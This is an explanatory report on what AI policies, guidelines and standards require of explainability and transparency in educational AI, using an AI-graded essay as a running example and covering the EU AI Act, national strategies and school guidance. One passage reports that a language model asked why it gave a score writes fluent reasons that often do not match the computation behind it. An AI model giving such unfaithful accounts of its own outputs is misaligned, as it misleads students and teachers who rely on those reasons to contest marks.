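# Explainability requirements for AI in education: what policies, guidelines and standards ask, and whether they make systems transparent and safe

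## Explainability, transparency and safety in educational AI

Artificial intelligence in education covers software that marks essays, places pupils in courses, watches candidates during exams, predicts who will drop out and tutors children. Governments, international bodies, schools and universities have published many policy documents about it. "Policy document" here means any strategy, guideline, law, standard or institutional policy on how people should build or use AI. Many of these documents call for the software to be transparent or explainable. The reasoning is that people who can see how a system works, and why it gave a particular result, can catch its mistakes before they harm a learner. Whether this happens depends on the system, on what "transparent" and "explainable" mean, and on how binding the document is.

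### The systems

Automated essay graders predict the score a human marker would give a piece of writing. Older ones used features their designers had chosen, such as vocabulary, syntax and mechanics, so an expert could see how each affected the score. Many newer ones are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which learn their own numerical representations of a text. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) point out in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* that these representations are much harder to describe in terms a marker would recognise.

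The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, include four types of educational AI among their worked examples. Admissions tools evaluate applications and recommend whom to accept. School-assignment systems allocate children to public schools using data such as home address, catchment boundaries, available places and whether a sibling already attends. Placement tools test new students and recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. Exam-monitoring software looks for signs of cheating by using facial recognition, analysing keystrokes or viewing the candidate's screen.

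Dropout predictors, or early warning systems, estimate which pupils are likely to fail or leave. Some are very simple. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) gives the example of a rule that triggers a warning when a pupil's grade average falls below a set level. Others are machine-learning models trained on years of pupil records. Tutoring systems choose exercises, adjust their difficulty and give feedback. General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on any subject, and pupils use them for schoolwork although they were not designed for a particular course or age group.

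How people use the output matters at least as much as the type of software. Summative assessment counts towards a grade or qualification, while formative assessment only gives feedback to help learning. A seemingly formative tutoring program that reports a pupil's strengths and weaknesses becomes part of a summative assessment if the teacher uses those reports to set the final grade, and the European Commission draft treats it accordingly.

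### One essay, four concepts

The European Digital Education Hub, an online community for educators set up by the European Commission, convened a working group on explainable AI. The group's report, *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge et al., 2025), places transparency and interpretability on the technical side, and explainability and understandability on the human side. A system that gives a student's essay 50 out of 100 can illustrate how the four differ.

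Transparency means making information about the system available to the people concerned. Bellas and colleagues list the data, the model, the development process, the outcomes with their limitations, and the purpose. For the essay, that would include telling the student that software marked it, and publishing what kind of essays the developer trained the software on and how often it agrees with human markers. With all this information, the student might still not know why the essay got a mark of 50.

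Interpretability is how far a person can follow the way the system turns inputs into outputs. It is a property of the model itself, present to some degree whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, built a scorer for short answers that has a good deal of it. A language model first extracts up to 15 statements that occur in students' answers. It then labels each new answer 2, 1 or 0 for every statement, depending on whether the answer contains a direct paraphrase, a partial one or none. The score depends on a plain sum,

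$$\eta = \sum_i w_{i,f(r,c_i)}$$

where $f(r,c_i)$ is the label that answer $r$ received for statement $c_i$, and $w$ is the weight that training attached to that label. Fixed thresholds divide the range of $\eta$ into score bands. Someone who thinks a label is wrong can change it and recompute the score by hand. (The labelling step is still the work of an opaque language model, so the reader can follow everything from the labels onward but can only check the labels themselves against the answer.)

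Explainability is the ability to give a particular person an account of why a system produced an output, or of how it behaves in general. The developer of an interpretable grader can simply show the calculation. An opaque grader needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Hemenway and Wolfe described each essay by 61 observable features, trained a second model to reproduce the grader's scores from those features, and examined which features mattered most in the second model. They stress that this method describes how the grader behaves but does not reveal its internal computation.

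An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output. A language model asked why it gave a score of 50 will write fluent reasons, but Kim and colleagues single these out as unfaithful because they often don't match the computation that produced the score.

An explanation is understandable if the person who receives it can make sense of it. A ranked list of 61 feature weights could be faithful but of no use to a 13-year-old. The same student could understand "Your second paragraph makes a claim without evidence", even though this might have had nothing to do with the mark.

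Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed EU, US and UK documents in *Explainability in AI Policies* and noted that the people who write AI standards have no agreed definition of explainability or interpretability. The relevant recital of the AI Act treats explainability as part of transparency. A requirement for "transparency" can therefore mean publishing a description of the training data or giving a reason for one student's mark, and readers have to check the details to find out which.

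People also need different information about an AI-graded essay depending on their role. The student needs to know why they lost marks, whether a human checked the result and how to challenge it. If the essay was only practice, the student mainly needs to know how to do better next time. The teacher needs an explanation of the essay's mark that is detailed enough to decide whether to overrule it, and clear enough to share with the student and parents. The head teacher needs to know how the grader behaves across the whole school, whether it suits the school's assessment policy, and who is responsible for its errors. A regulator can learn little from a single essay, because bias against a group of pupils shows up only across many marks. The regulator therefore needs scores broken down by group, and records that let an auditor reconstruct how the system reached them.

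### What counts as safe

Safety here means protecting learners from harm. An AI system can harm them by contributing to a wrong decision, such as an undeserved fail, a place in the wrong class or a false accusation of cheating, or through what it writes and how it interacts with them. England's Department for Education concentrates on content and interaction in its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, which it updated in January 2026. Under the standards, products should block harmful material, alert the school's safeguarding lead to worrying disclosures, hold back full solutions until the learner has made a genuine attempt, and avoid posing as a person. The update added sections on mental health, on cognitive, emotional and social development, and on manipulation, as Chantler-Hicks reported in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*.

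It is tempting to assume that transparency and safety travel together. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is a case of openness without safety. Twice a year, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list of pupils with a green, yellow or red label beside each name for low, moderate or high risk. The method was public. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020), a paper about a different system, could summarise it from the literature: the software searches through candidate models, keeps a subset of the best and averages them. (That makes it transparent without making it very interpretable, since few people could follow an average of many models to a given pupil's label.)

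The Markup reported in *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023) that when Wisconsin's early warning system predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. False alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black pupils and 18 points more common for Hispanic pupils than for white pupils, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

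The error rate was partly due to the state's decision to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dropouts, as the reporter who investigated the system explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*. The reporter also said that predictions of graduation were right 97% of the time. An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pupils will not graduate on time, and the system flags 320 pupils, including 80 of those 100. Three quarters of the flags are wrong, but 660 of the 680 pupils without a flag, or 97%, graduate on time.

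How much the false labels hurt pupils is less certain than how often they occurred. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction* (2023), which used nearly a decade of the system's data, found that it sorted pupils accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, though it may also have had no benefit. The Markup's investigation raised the possibility that the labels lowered teachers' expectations of pupils of colour. The system may also have been less transparent to pupils than to researchers, who could read about its method. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), one student whom the system might have scored had never heard of such a thing, and described being "thrown for a loop" on learning that an algorithm used race to predict pupils' futures.

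*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the opposite case, a trial of LearnLM, a language model that Google tuned for teaching. Nobody can trace why such a model picks one sentence over another. Google and the tutoring company Eedi tested it in mathematics lessons with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked each of the 3,617 messages the model drafted before any pupil saw it, and approved 74.4% without a change. When the tutors later reviewed the messages they had altered, they found no harmful content and five factual errors, about 0.1% of all drafts.

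The later review covered only the altered messages, so it would not have caught an error that a tutor had missed the first time. The trial also shows only that the model was safe under constant human supervision, not that a chatbot would be safe for a child to use alone. Still, any safety the pupils had came from testing and checking, neither of which required an explanation of the model.

### The documents and their force

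Policy documents differ in who issues them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A government or international body | No legal penalty; it sets aims and spending priorities |
| Guideline | A ministry, regulator or international body | Usually no direct penalty, though a regulator may use it as a yardstick |
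| Law | A legislature | Fines, orders or lawsuits, if somebody enforces it |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing by itself; a company may lose a certificate, or a legal advantage where a law relies on the standard |
| Institutional policy | A school, university or district | Internal discipline for staff and students, with no direct hold on the software company |
| Purchasing condition | The buyer, in a tender or contract | The supplier loses the sale or breaches the contract |

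A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. England's "product safety standards", for example, are government guidance, addressed mainly to suppliers but also meant to help schools choose products. The European Commission's guidelines interpret a binding law but are not binding themselves. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Voluntary guidance can also become binding on a supplier if a school copies it into their contract.

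### The claim and its premises

The claim that policy documents make educational AI transparent and safe is an argument with five premises:

1. The document contains a definite requirement.
2. The requirement binds someone, for the systems that schools use.
3. It is possible to meet the requirement.
4. Those whom it binds do meet it in practice.
5. Meeting it makes learners safer, or better able to contest decisions.

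For a document to have the effect claimed for it, all five conditions must hold. Even if each held for four documents in five, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third of documents ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The conditions are probably not independent, since a clear duty is easier to enforce than a vague one, so this is only a rough illustration of how quickly moderate doubts add up.

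The essay with 50 out of 100 shows where each premise could fail. The student could demand the criteria and the marks lost on each if there were a duty to state them, but "AI should be explainable" is too vague to give the student anything to demand. Bellas and colleagues observe that even the AI Act never explicitly says that AI must be explainable, although it gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. A definite duty might still not cover the grader if the essay was practice work outside the law's high-risk category, or if the duty is not yet in force. The Act's high-risk rules for education apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. It may also be impossible for anyone to explain this kind of grader faithfully, or the supplier may be able to produce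 a faithful explanation and never do so.

The fifth premise is the easiest to take for granted. Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests since December 2023, with humans reviewing a quarter of the scores. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, and that the latest round raised more than 13,300 scores. Humans had originally given 42% of those scores, so the corrections can't all be attributed to the engine. The director of a Texas school accountability centre attributed the surge to school districts' growing awareness of the automated scoring and of the review process. If she is right, limited transparency helped many pupils because their districts could also request a human re-mark.

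## What national AI strategies mean by explainability

The first premise is that the document contains a definite requirement, meaning that a reader can tell who must explain what to whom, and could recognise a failure to do it. We start with national AI strategies because their vocabulary often reappears in later laws and guidance. Much of that vocabulary comes from three international texts published between 2019 and 2021.

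### From "explicability" to the strategies of 2025 and 2026

In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines use the term "explicability", as do the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls in their framework for AI ethics. *Education for AI, not AI for Education* (Schiff, 2021) notes that explicability is the only one of the framework's five principles that does not come from medical ethics.

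Under the expert group's guidelines, as Nannini and colleagues summarise them, people should be able to understand and challenge a system's capabilities, purpose and decisions, but the decisions need to be explainable only "to the extent possible". If a model is too opaque, its developer can use other measures instead, such as keeping traceable records. How much the developer should do depends on how much harm a wrong output would cause. So if a student asked why their essay got 50 out of 100, the developer could reply that nobody can explain the mark and still follow the guidelines by keeping good records.

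The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles a month later. The 2019 text said that those who build or run AI should give people "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that anyone harmed by the decision could challenge it. This is much closer to what the student needs. A 2024 revision extended this information to the sources of data but added the words "where feasible and useful", without specifying who decides what is feasible. The principles are a political commitment between governments and do not legally bind software companies.

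The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, has the strongest wording of the three. It says that a decision should come with a "meaningful explanation" if its effect on someone is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. This would presumably cover a fail in a final exam but not a mark for a practice essay. The provision is nearly a definite requirement, because it specifies when an explanation is due and who should receive it. However, it gives no test for whether an explanation is meaningful, and UNESCO recommendations only invite governments to act.

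National documents have mostly kept the vocabulary and shortened the treatment. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, collected one document for each of ten countries that lead in AI and extracted the passages on the two concepts. The passages ranged from 73 to 601 words, and the median was about 130. The sample is a mixed bag, because they took the first suitable result of a Google search for each country. The American text was written for the intelligence services, and one of their quotations seems to come from the guidelines of a Bavarian broadcaster. But the excerpts show how differently governments use the same words:

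- **China (2019).** The transparency and interpretability of AI systems "should be improved continuously". The sentence names nobody who has to do this and sets no level to reach. A developer who made a tiny improvement every year would comply indefinitely.
- **United Kingdom (2021).** In a framework for automated decisions by government, the explanation "needs to be appropriate for your audience, expert or non-expert". A diverse team that includes end users should also scrutinise it. A civil servant could act on this, and a colleague could check whether they had. It is still guidance, and it is addressed to public bodies and not to the companies that sell software to schools.
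- **Israel (2023).** Explainability is the ability to explain how a system operates "or to provide the reasons for a specific AI-based decision". The "or" matters a great deal. A supplier could meet this definition with a general description of its essay grader and never give a reason for any student's mark. The same policy warns that broad explainability requirements could be technically complex, expensive and bad for innovation.

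The US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) came closer to answering the student's question. According to Nannini and colleagues, it calls for notices and explanations that are "clear, timely, understandable, and accessible", and for explanations that suit their purpose, their audience and the level of risk. That would be a usable standard, but the Blueprint was never binding.

The newest strategies have moved away from explainability. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises the policies of eight jurisdictions as of August 2026. The UK's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 is about computing power, data, talent and adoption. Explainability remains in a 2023 White Paper, as part of one of five principles that existing regulators interpret for their own sectors. Singapore's frameworks, including one for AI agents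 published in January 2026, are voluntary.

The US *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has more than 90 actions, most of them about innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It treats explainability as an unsolved research problem, acknowledging that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It recommends an interpretability research programme led by the defence research agency DARPA, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. In 2019 the goal was for developers to explain outputs to the people affected, whereas the 2025 plan seeks scientific advances that would let the government rely on the models. Both goals are sensible, but only the 2019 goal would lead to students receiving explanations.

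India's *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 are closer to the older idea of explainability. One of their seven principles, "Understandable by Design", says that AI systems should provide explanations and disclosures that users and regulators can understand, as far as technically feasible. Prabhakar and colleagues classify these guidelines, too, as voluntary.

### A review of the wording up to 2023

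Nannini and colleagues made the first systematic study of how governments write about explainability. They finished collecting documents in February 2023, so the study is dated, but it is still the most detailed account of why the policies are worded as they are.

They gathered official documents published from 2018 onwards in the EU, the US and the UK, and sorted them into communications, reports, regulations and standards. Their appendix lists 32 items in the first three groups, 12 from the EU and 10 each from the US and the UK, and has a separate table of standards. They left out passages in which "explanation" meant one person justifying business conduct to another. They first used thematic analysis to identify what the documents had in common on explainability and related ideas such as transparency and trustworthiness. They then used gap analysis to compare those themes with research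 on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics, and to find where policy differed from what researchers knew.

The first finding was that documents typically mentioned explainability without specifying who needed the explanation, for what purpose or of what kind. Even "end-user" could mean either the person operating the system or the person receiving the explanation. In a school, those are often the teacher and the student. When governments did produce detailed work, it tended not to influence documents with more political weight. In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published a thorough guide, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, with separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and managers, but it remained guidance to industry. In the US, technical reports on explainability had little visible effect on the frameworks that followed.

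Second, governments treated explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk. It was meant to help regulators and companies oversee a system, and only secondarily to help the people the system affected. During the drafting of the AI Act, for example, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in September 2022 a right to an explanation covering the decision-making procedure, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The member states' text of November 2022 had no such right and instead emphasised technical documentation, instructions for use and logs. According to the paper, the changes shifted the focus from users' demands for explanations to traceability and oversight.

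Their third point was that the draft Act required high-risk systems to be sufficiently transparent but left providers to decide what kind of explanation, if any, this called for. Good explanations take time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets or supply evidence to someone who sues. A provider with no interest in explainability is therefore likely to choose the easiest option that could pass as compliance. Nannini and colleagues infer this from research on how companies handle fairness rules; they did not observe companies doing it with explanations.

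Several of the documents the study examined have since changed or been withdrawn. The final AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, which makes it stronger on this point than the 2022 draft. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In the US, President Biden issued an executive order on AI eight months after the study's cut-off, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The country still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Outside the study's three jurisdictions, Japan and South Korea have passed national AI laws, although Japan's has no fines for private companies.

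The finding that definitions are coarse remains more accurate than the account of the EU. The Indian and American documents of 2025 also do not specify what an adequate explanation would contain.

### Transparency that leaves the explanation out

Vague strategies might matter little if legislators then turned them into precise duties. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) gives some idea of what happens at that stage. Sloane and Wüllhorst read 129 laws, bills, local ordinances and similar texts from Europe, the US and Canada, dated between July 2016 and October 2023. They coded the 157 transparency measures they found, which fell into six patterns. The last column applies each pattern to an automated essay grader.

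| Pattern | Share of the 157 measures | What it would mean for an essay grader |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 35% | Someone evaluates the grader's risks, before or after schools start to use it |
| Disclosure | 27% | Students learn that software marks their essays |
| Audit | 16% | An auditor compares how the grader behaves with how it should, for example across ethnic groups |
| Inventory | 13% | The grader appears in a list of the systems an authority uses |
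| Human in the loop | 8% | A person supervises the marking, or a student can ask for a human marker |
| Red teaming | 1% | Testers deliberately try to make the grader fail |

None of the six categories is a duty to tell a person why they got a particular result. Disclosure, as Sloane and Wüllhorst define it, usually means notice that an AI system is at work. The categories may include a few duties to explain. For example, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in Sloane and Wüllhorst's sample that never passed, would have required companies to tell users which features contributed to a decision, according to Nannini and colleagues. But if such duties had been common, they would probably have formed a category of their own.

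The table also shows that lawmakers can set requirements definite enough to check, such as whether an audit took place or a notice appeared on the screen. Most of these measures inform a regulator or the organisation itself rather than the student, though that may well be the better way to find a biased grader.

About 90% of the texts come from the US, where legislators introduce many bills that never become law, and 55% of the sample was not in force. The shares therefore reflect what lawmakers proposed more than what anyone has to do. Of the 129 texts, 48 contained no transparency measure, though some of those may not have needed one. For example, the sample includes New York's moratorium on facial recognition in schools, and a school that cannot use a system has no outputs to explain.

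### Education as a supplier of workers

A strategy could still be useful to schools if it singled out educational AI as an area that needs rules. Schiff looked for this in 24 national strategies, about 1,500 pages, published between 2016 and the beginning of 2020. He distinguished two meanings of "AI and education". "Education for AI" means training experts, preparing workers and teaching the public about the technology. "AI for education" means using AI in teaching or in running schools.

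Education was a priority in 21 of the 24 strategies, but this nearly always meant education for AI, which all 24 discussed. Only nine discussed AI for education in any depth, and only five of these covered both teaching and administrative tools. Schiff also coded for healthcare and found that at least 21 of the 24 discussed medical uses, so the strategies did not neglect sector-specific uses of AI in general. He attributes the neglect of AI for education to governments seeing education as a means to economic competitiveness, which led them to overlook how AI might affect pupils.

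The strategies discussed the ethics of classroom AI even less often. Schiff had planned to code for it but gave up because there was too little to count. Spain's strategy had perhaps the most robust comment, a brief warning that the benefits are "not risk-free and require proper application". Australia's contained one example, about discriminatory fees for reviewing academic theses. India's 2018 strategy proposed software to predict which students would drop out and to automate teacher transfers. The people affected might want those predictions and transfers explained.

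The strategies cover bias, privacy and transparency at length in general terms, but they hardly ever apply these principles to educational uses of AI. As an example of how they might, Schiff suggests that governments could require institutions that use algorithms to publish explanations of their decisions, document them and set up a place to contest them. These three duties are more specific than almost anything in the strategies he read.

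One person did all the coding, and the sample ends before ChatGPT brought AI into ordinary homework, so the proportions may be different today. But the older way of thinking persists. In the criteria that Prabhakar and colleagues published in 2026, education appears as retraining for workers, public awareness and one of several areas of public benefit.

### Scoring two current strategies

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a way to grade what a country's AI policy provides on paper. It has 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. Transparency and explainability together form one of four criteria in the category on people's rights, so they carry 5% of the total. An evaluator gives a score from 1 to 5 on three questions:

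- Does the policy specify transparency requirements, such as documentation of data, algorithms and decision-making?
- Does it encourage or mandate methods that make AI systems more understandable?
- Does it consider whether people without expertise can understand the system?

A score of 1 means that a proper search found nothing. A 2 means that the policy acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment, and a 3 means that it contains a concrete but incomplete provision. A 4 requires clear provisions that show how the commitment works. To score 5 on explainability methods, a policy would need to address different types of explanation and the needs of different people.

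The scale is meant to be applied to a country's whole body of policy by at least two independent evaluators, and its developers have not published explainability scores for any country. Applying it to single documents is only an illustration, but the two strategies of 2025 might score as follows.

| Question | US *AI Action Plan* | India's *AI Governance Guidelines* |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | 2 | 3 |
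| Explainability methods | 2 | 2 |
| Understandable to non-experts | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The American plan gets a 2 for transparency because it proposes testing AI systems for transparency but does not define the term. It also gets a 2 for methods because it funds interpretability research but does not encourage anyone to use the results. It does not address explanations for ordinary people. India's guidelines recommend that companies publish transparency reports, which is a concrete but incomplete measure. They also make understandability for users a separate principle, though a stricter evaluator could give this a 2 because they provide so little detail. They do not specify which methods to use.

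The two averages differ by a full point, which at a weight of 5% would change the overall score by 0.05. A country could neglect explainability almost entirely and still score well overall, which is one reason the authors tell readers to look at each category's results first.

The scores measure how detailed a policy is, not whether it is binding. The framework scores legal force separately. On that scale, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* would get a 2. This separation is the most useful part of the method, because students need policies that are both detailed and binding. A policy can describe a good explanation at length without requiring anyone to give one, and a fully binding law can leave "explanation" undefined.

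### Ethics-washing, or a division of labour

Critics see the vague wording as "ethics-washing", which means talking about ethics in order to delay or avoid binding regulation. Applied to explainability, their argument is roughly that if a document leaves the term undefined, each company can choose its own meaning. The easiest choice is a general description that shows the system in a good light but doesn't tell anyone how to challenge a result. The company can then truthfully claim to follow the principle. Because it appears to be dealing with the problem, governments face less pressure to pass a law.

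Nannini and colleagues make the middle part of this argument, and add that companies could also choose whichever country's principles suit them best. The best-known example of the political part is the EU expert group. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues report that industry representatives largely dominated the 52-member group, and that civil society and academia had only limited representation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the result "ethics washing" in 2019.

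Ulnicane and colleagues also suggest a less cynical source of vagueness. They analysed 49 AI policy documents that governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and others in the EU and the US published between 2016 and 2018. The documents shared a story, in which a handful of large companies had too much control over AI, and the remedy was a more active state and more public involvement. Yet they hardly ever defined "governance", and used the word loosely for anything to do with government, ethics or regulation. The state was supposed to promote AI and also to protect people from it. The researchers read this as an attempt to appeal to both sides of a public controversy. "Explainable AI" could serve the same purpose, since it is hard to be against it until someone specifies what it will cost. (This is an extrapolation, as they studied governance and deliberately left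 ethics guidelines out of their sample.)

Defenders of the strategies reply that a strategy should set a direction and leave the details to later laws, guidance and standards, which can be updated as the technology changes. Prabhakar and colleagues take a similar view of how these instruments fit together, and argue that judging a country by its best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. There are also good technical reasons not to fix a definition too early, because researchers disagree on what makes an explanation good, and a 2019 strategy that prescribed a particular method would have been out of date when chatbots arrived.

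The EU's record gives the defenders considerable support. The expert group's guidelines came out in April 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act became law in 2024. If the guidelines were meant to prevent binding regulation, they failed. They may still have weakened or delayed it, but showing that would require knowing what the EU would have done without them.

Elsewhere, the defence of vague wording as a first step looks weaker. In the US, the Blueprint's promise of clear and timely explanations led to no federal law, and the executive order that followed it lasted about 15 months. The UK has left its explainability principle to sector regulators, so its effect depends on each regulator's powers and resources. India's guidelines are too recent to judge. Vague wording is a reasonable first step if a second follows, but so far that has happened in only some places.

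Leaving the details to later authors works only if the strategy directs them to the problem, and most of the strategies Schiff read directed them to the labour market. Someone drafting rules for school software that grades essays or predicts dropout would have found very little guidance in them.

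## What guidance for schools and universities asks

National strategies mostly leave the details to others, which for schools and universities often means the ministries and international bodies that write for teachers, and the universities themselves. Most of what they have written is advice. An OECD review found that, as of 2024, most countries relied on non-binding guidance from schools or ministries for generative AI, and only a minority proposed rules specific to education. *Governing AI in Education* (Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and compares documents that UNESCO, UNICEF, the OECD, the EU and other international bodies published between 2018 and September 2025. These bodies agree on the value of transparency and accountability, but their documents lack education-specific indicators for monitoring whether schools achieve them.

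### Eight documents side by side

The European Commission published its *Ethical guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* on 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, and a revised edition, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching*, in 2026. UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* and the *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, which Australia's education ministers agreed to, both date from 2023.

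In July 2025, the US Department of Education included principles for responsible AI in a letter about how schools may spend federal money. North Carolina's education department issued guidelines in January 2024. Stanford University's 2023 policy and the University of Sydney's current assessment rules show what universities typically concentrate on. The table gives each document's main provision on transparency or explanation.

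| Document | Force | Who should explain | To whom | What | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2022 | Non-binding | Not specified | Teachers and school leaders | How assessment and personalisation algorithms work | The school's own review |
| EU guidelines, 2026 | Non-binding | The supplier, and the school | The school; teachers, students and parents | The tool's decision logic; decisions made with its help | The school's own review |
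| UNESCO, 2023 | Non-binding | Companies that provide generative AI | Government agencies | Data sources, methods and services | Left to governments |
| Australia, 2023 | Non-binding | Suppliers | Users | Methods, in broad terms, and possible biases | No test specified |
| US federal letter, 2025 | Non-binding | Not specified | Parents, teachers and others | How AI systems function | No test specified |
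| North Carolina, 2024 | Non-binding | Students | Teachers | How they used AI, with links to their chats | The teacher reads the statement |
| Stanford, 2023 | Binding on students | Students | Instructors | Any more than incidental use of AI | Disciplinary process |
| Sydney | Binding on students | Students | Markers | Their use of AI in assignments | Disciplinary process |

UNESCO's provision is the most specific of those addressed to suppliers, because it sets out who should explain what to whom. However, the explanation goes to a government agency, so the student whose essay got 50 out of 100 would learn nothing from it directly. The Australian framework would give the student a little more. It says suppliers should make sure that users "broadly understand" a tool's methods, which one page of general description might achieve. But it also says that people affected by a tool should have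 a chance to question its outputs and any decisions based on them.

The only people in the table who can be punished for failing to explain themselves are students.

### The EU's questions for schools

The 2026 EU guidelines, written for the people who use AI in classrooms, rest on five ethical considerations. Explainability appears under "justified choice", which means that a school community should use knowledge, facts and data to justify the choices it makes together. An explanation in this sense helps the school decide whether to adopt a tool, and only indirectly helps a student understand a mark.

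The Commission adds that teachers and school leaders may not need to understand how a tool works, provided they can ask its supplier or the responsible authorities relevant questions. This is sensible, because a head teacher can judge an essay grader by how often it agrees with experienced markers, without knowing anything about neural networks. But the approach only works if the questions bring out that kind of evidence.

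There are ten questions under "transparency and explainability", five for teachers and five for the school. Only one mentions the supplier. The school has to answer five of the others for itself:

- whether the tool's suggestions make pedagogical sense
- whether students disclose their own use of AI
- whether the school checks if the tool behaves differently across groups of students
- who is responsible when an output is hard to interpret
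- whether the school regularly reviews if people understand and accept its use of AI

A supplier could help answer the remaining five questions, one of which mentions the supplier. The answers below are invented, but a supplier could truthfully give any of them about the essay grader.

| Question, in short | Possible answer | What the school still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Has the supplier documented how the tool works, including its decision logic? | "A language model assesses structure, argument and evidence against your marking criteria." | How often it agrees with human markers, and on whose essays |
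| Can teachers see examples of how it reaches decisions? | Two sample essays, marked 50 and 70, with comments | Whether the comments report what produced the marks |
| Do teachers understand why it makes its recommendations? | "It recommends work on evidence because the essay scored 2 out of 5 for evidence." | Why the essay scored 2 |
| Are its messages clear to teachers and students? | "Yes. For example: 'Support your claims with stronger evidence.'" | Whether the advice has anything to do with this essay |
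| Is there a procedure for explaining decisions in plain language? | "Teachers can share the comments with students and parents." | Anything that is not in the comments |

A school would learn more by asking how many of the last 1,000 essays that the AI grader marked near 50 would have been marked very differently by an experienced teacher. It could also ask how often the mark rises when a student follows the advice in the grader's comments. The supplier could answer both questions from test results without revealing trade secrets.

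Some of the Commission's best questions are under other headings. Under human oversight, schools should ask whether anyone has audited the tool for reliability in their context, and under fairness, whether anyone has tested it for bias before adoption. The Commission also recommends a pilot with specific evaluation criteria and a service agreement with the supplier. But it doesn't say what would count as a satisfactory audit, and a "no" to any of the questions doesn't necessarily rule a tool out. The school may just need to ask for clarification or add a safeguard.

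The guidelines then apply the questions to 11 school scenarios and highlight five questions for each. Only 11 of the 55 highlighted questions come under transparency, and none of them is the one about the supplier's documentation. In the scenario closest to our essay grader, a school pilots a generative tool that helps teachers score essays and write feedback. The only transparency question highlighted there is whether the tool's suggestions make pedagogical sense and fit the curriculum, which a teacher could answer without being given any explanation.

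The 2022 edition also said that understanding the system might be unnecessary, but it was a little more demanding in places. One of its five transparency questions was whether teachers and school leaders understood how specific assessment algorithms worked. Another was how reliable the system's predictions and assessments were. The 2022 edition said schools could put the questions to "the system providers", while the corresponding sentence in 2026 mentions only educators and school management. The 2026 edition also drops market surveillance authorities, the regulators who check products, from the list of public bodies that schools might consult. It still encourages schools to talk to suppliers, so these omissions may be careless editing rather than a change of policy.

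### Who needs which explanation

The European Digital Education Hub's report is much more specific about what an explanation could contain. Bellas and colleagues adapt a scheme that sorts explanations along four dimensions. Applied to the essay grader, it looks like this:

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Global: how the grader behaves across many essays | Local: why this essay got 50 |
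| Depth | Comprehensive: enough detail for a full review of the system | Selective: the main reason, for immediate feedback |
| Alternatives | Contrastive: why the essay got 50 and a classmate's got 60 | Non-contrastive: which factors mattered, with no comparison |
| Flow | Conditional: if an essay cites no evidence, it loses 10 marks | Correlational: essays with more evidence tend to score higher |

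The type of explanation needed depends on who is asking. Head teachers mainly need global explanations, while teachers mainly need local ones. Students may want a contrastive explanation, although comparing their essay with a classmate's could raise privacy problems. If-then rules are easy to act on but can oversimplify. Correlations are better for showing trends but harder to interpret.

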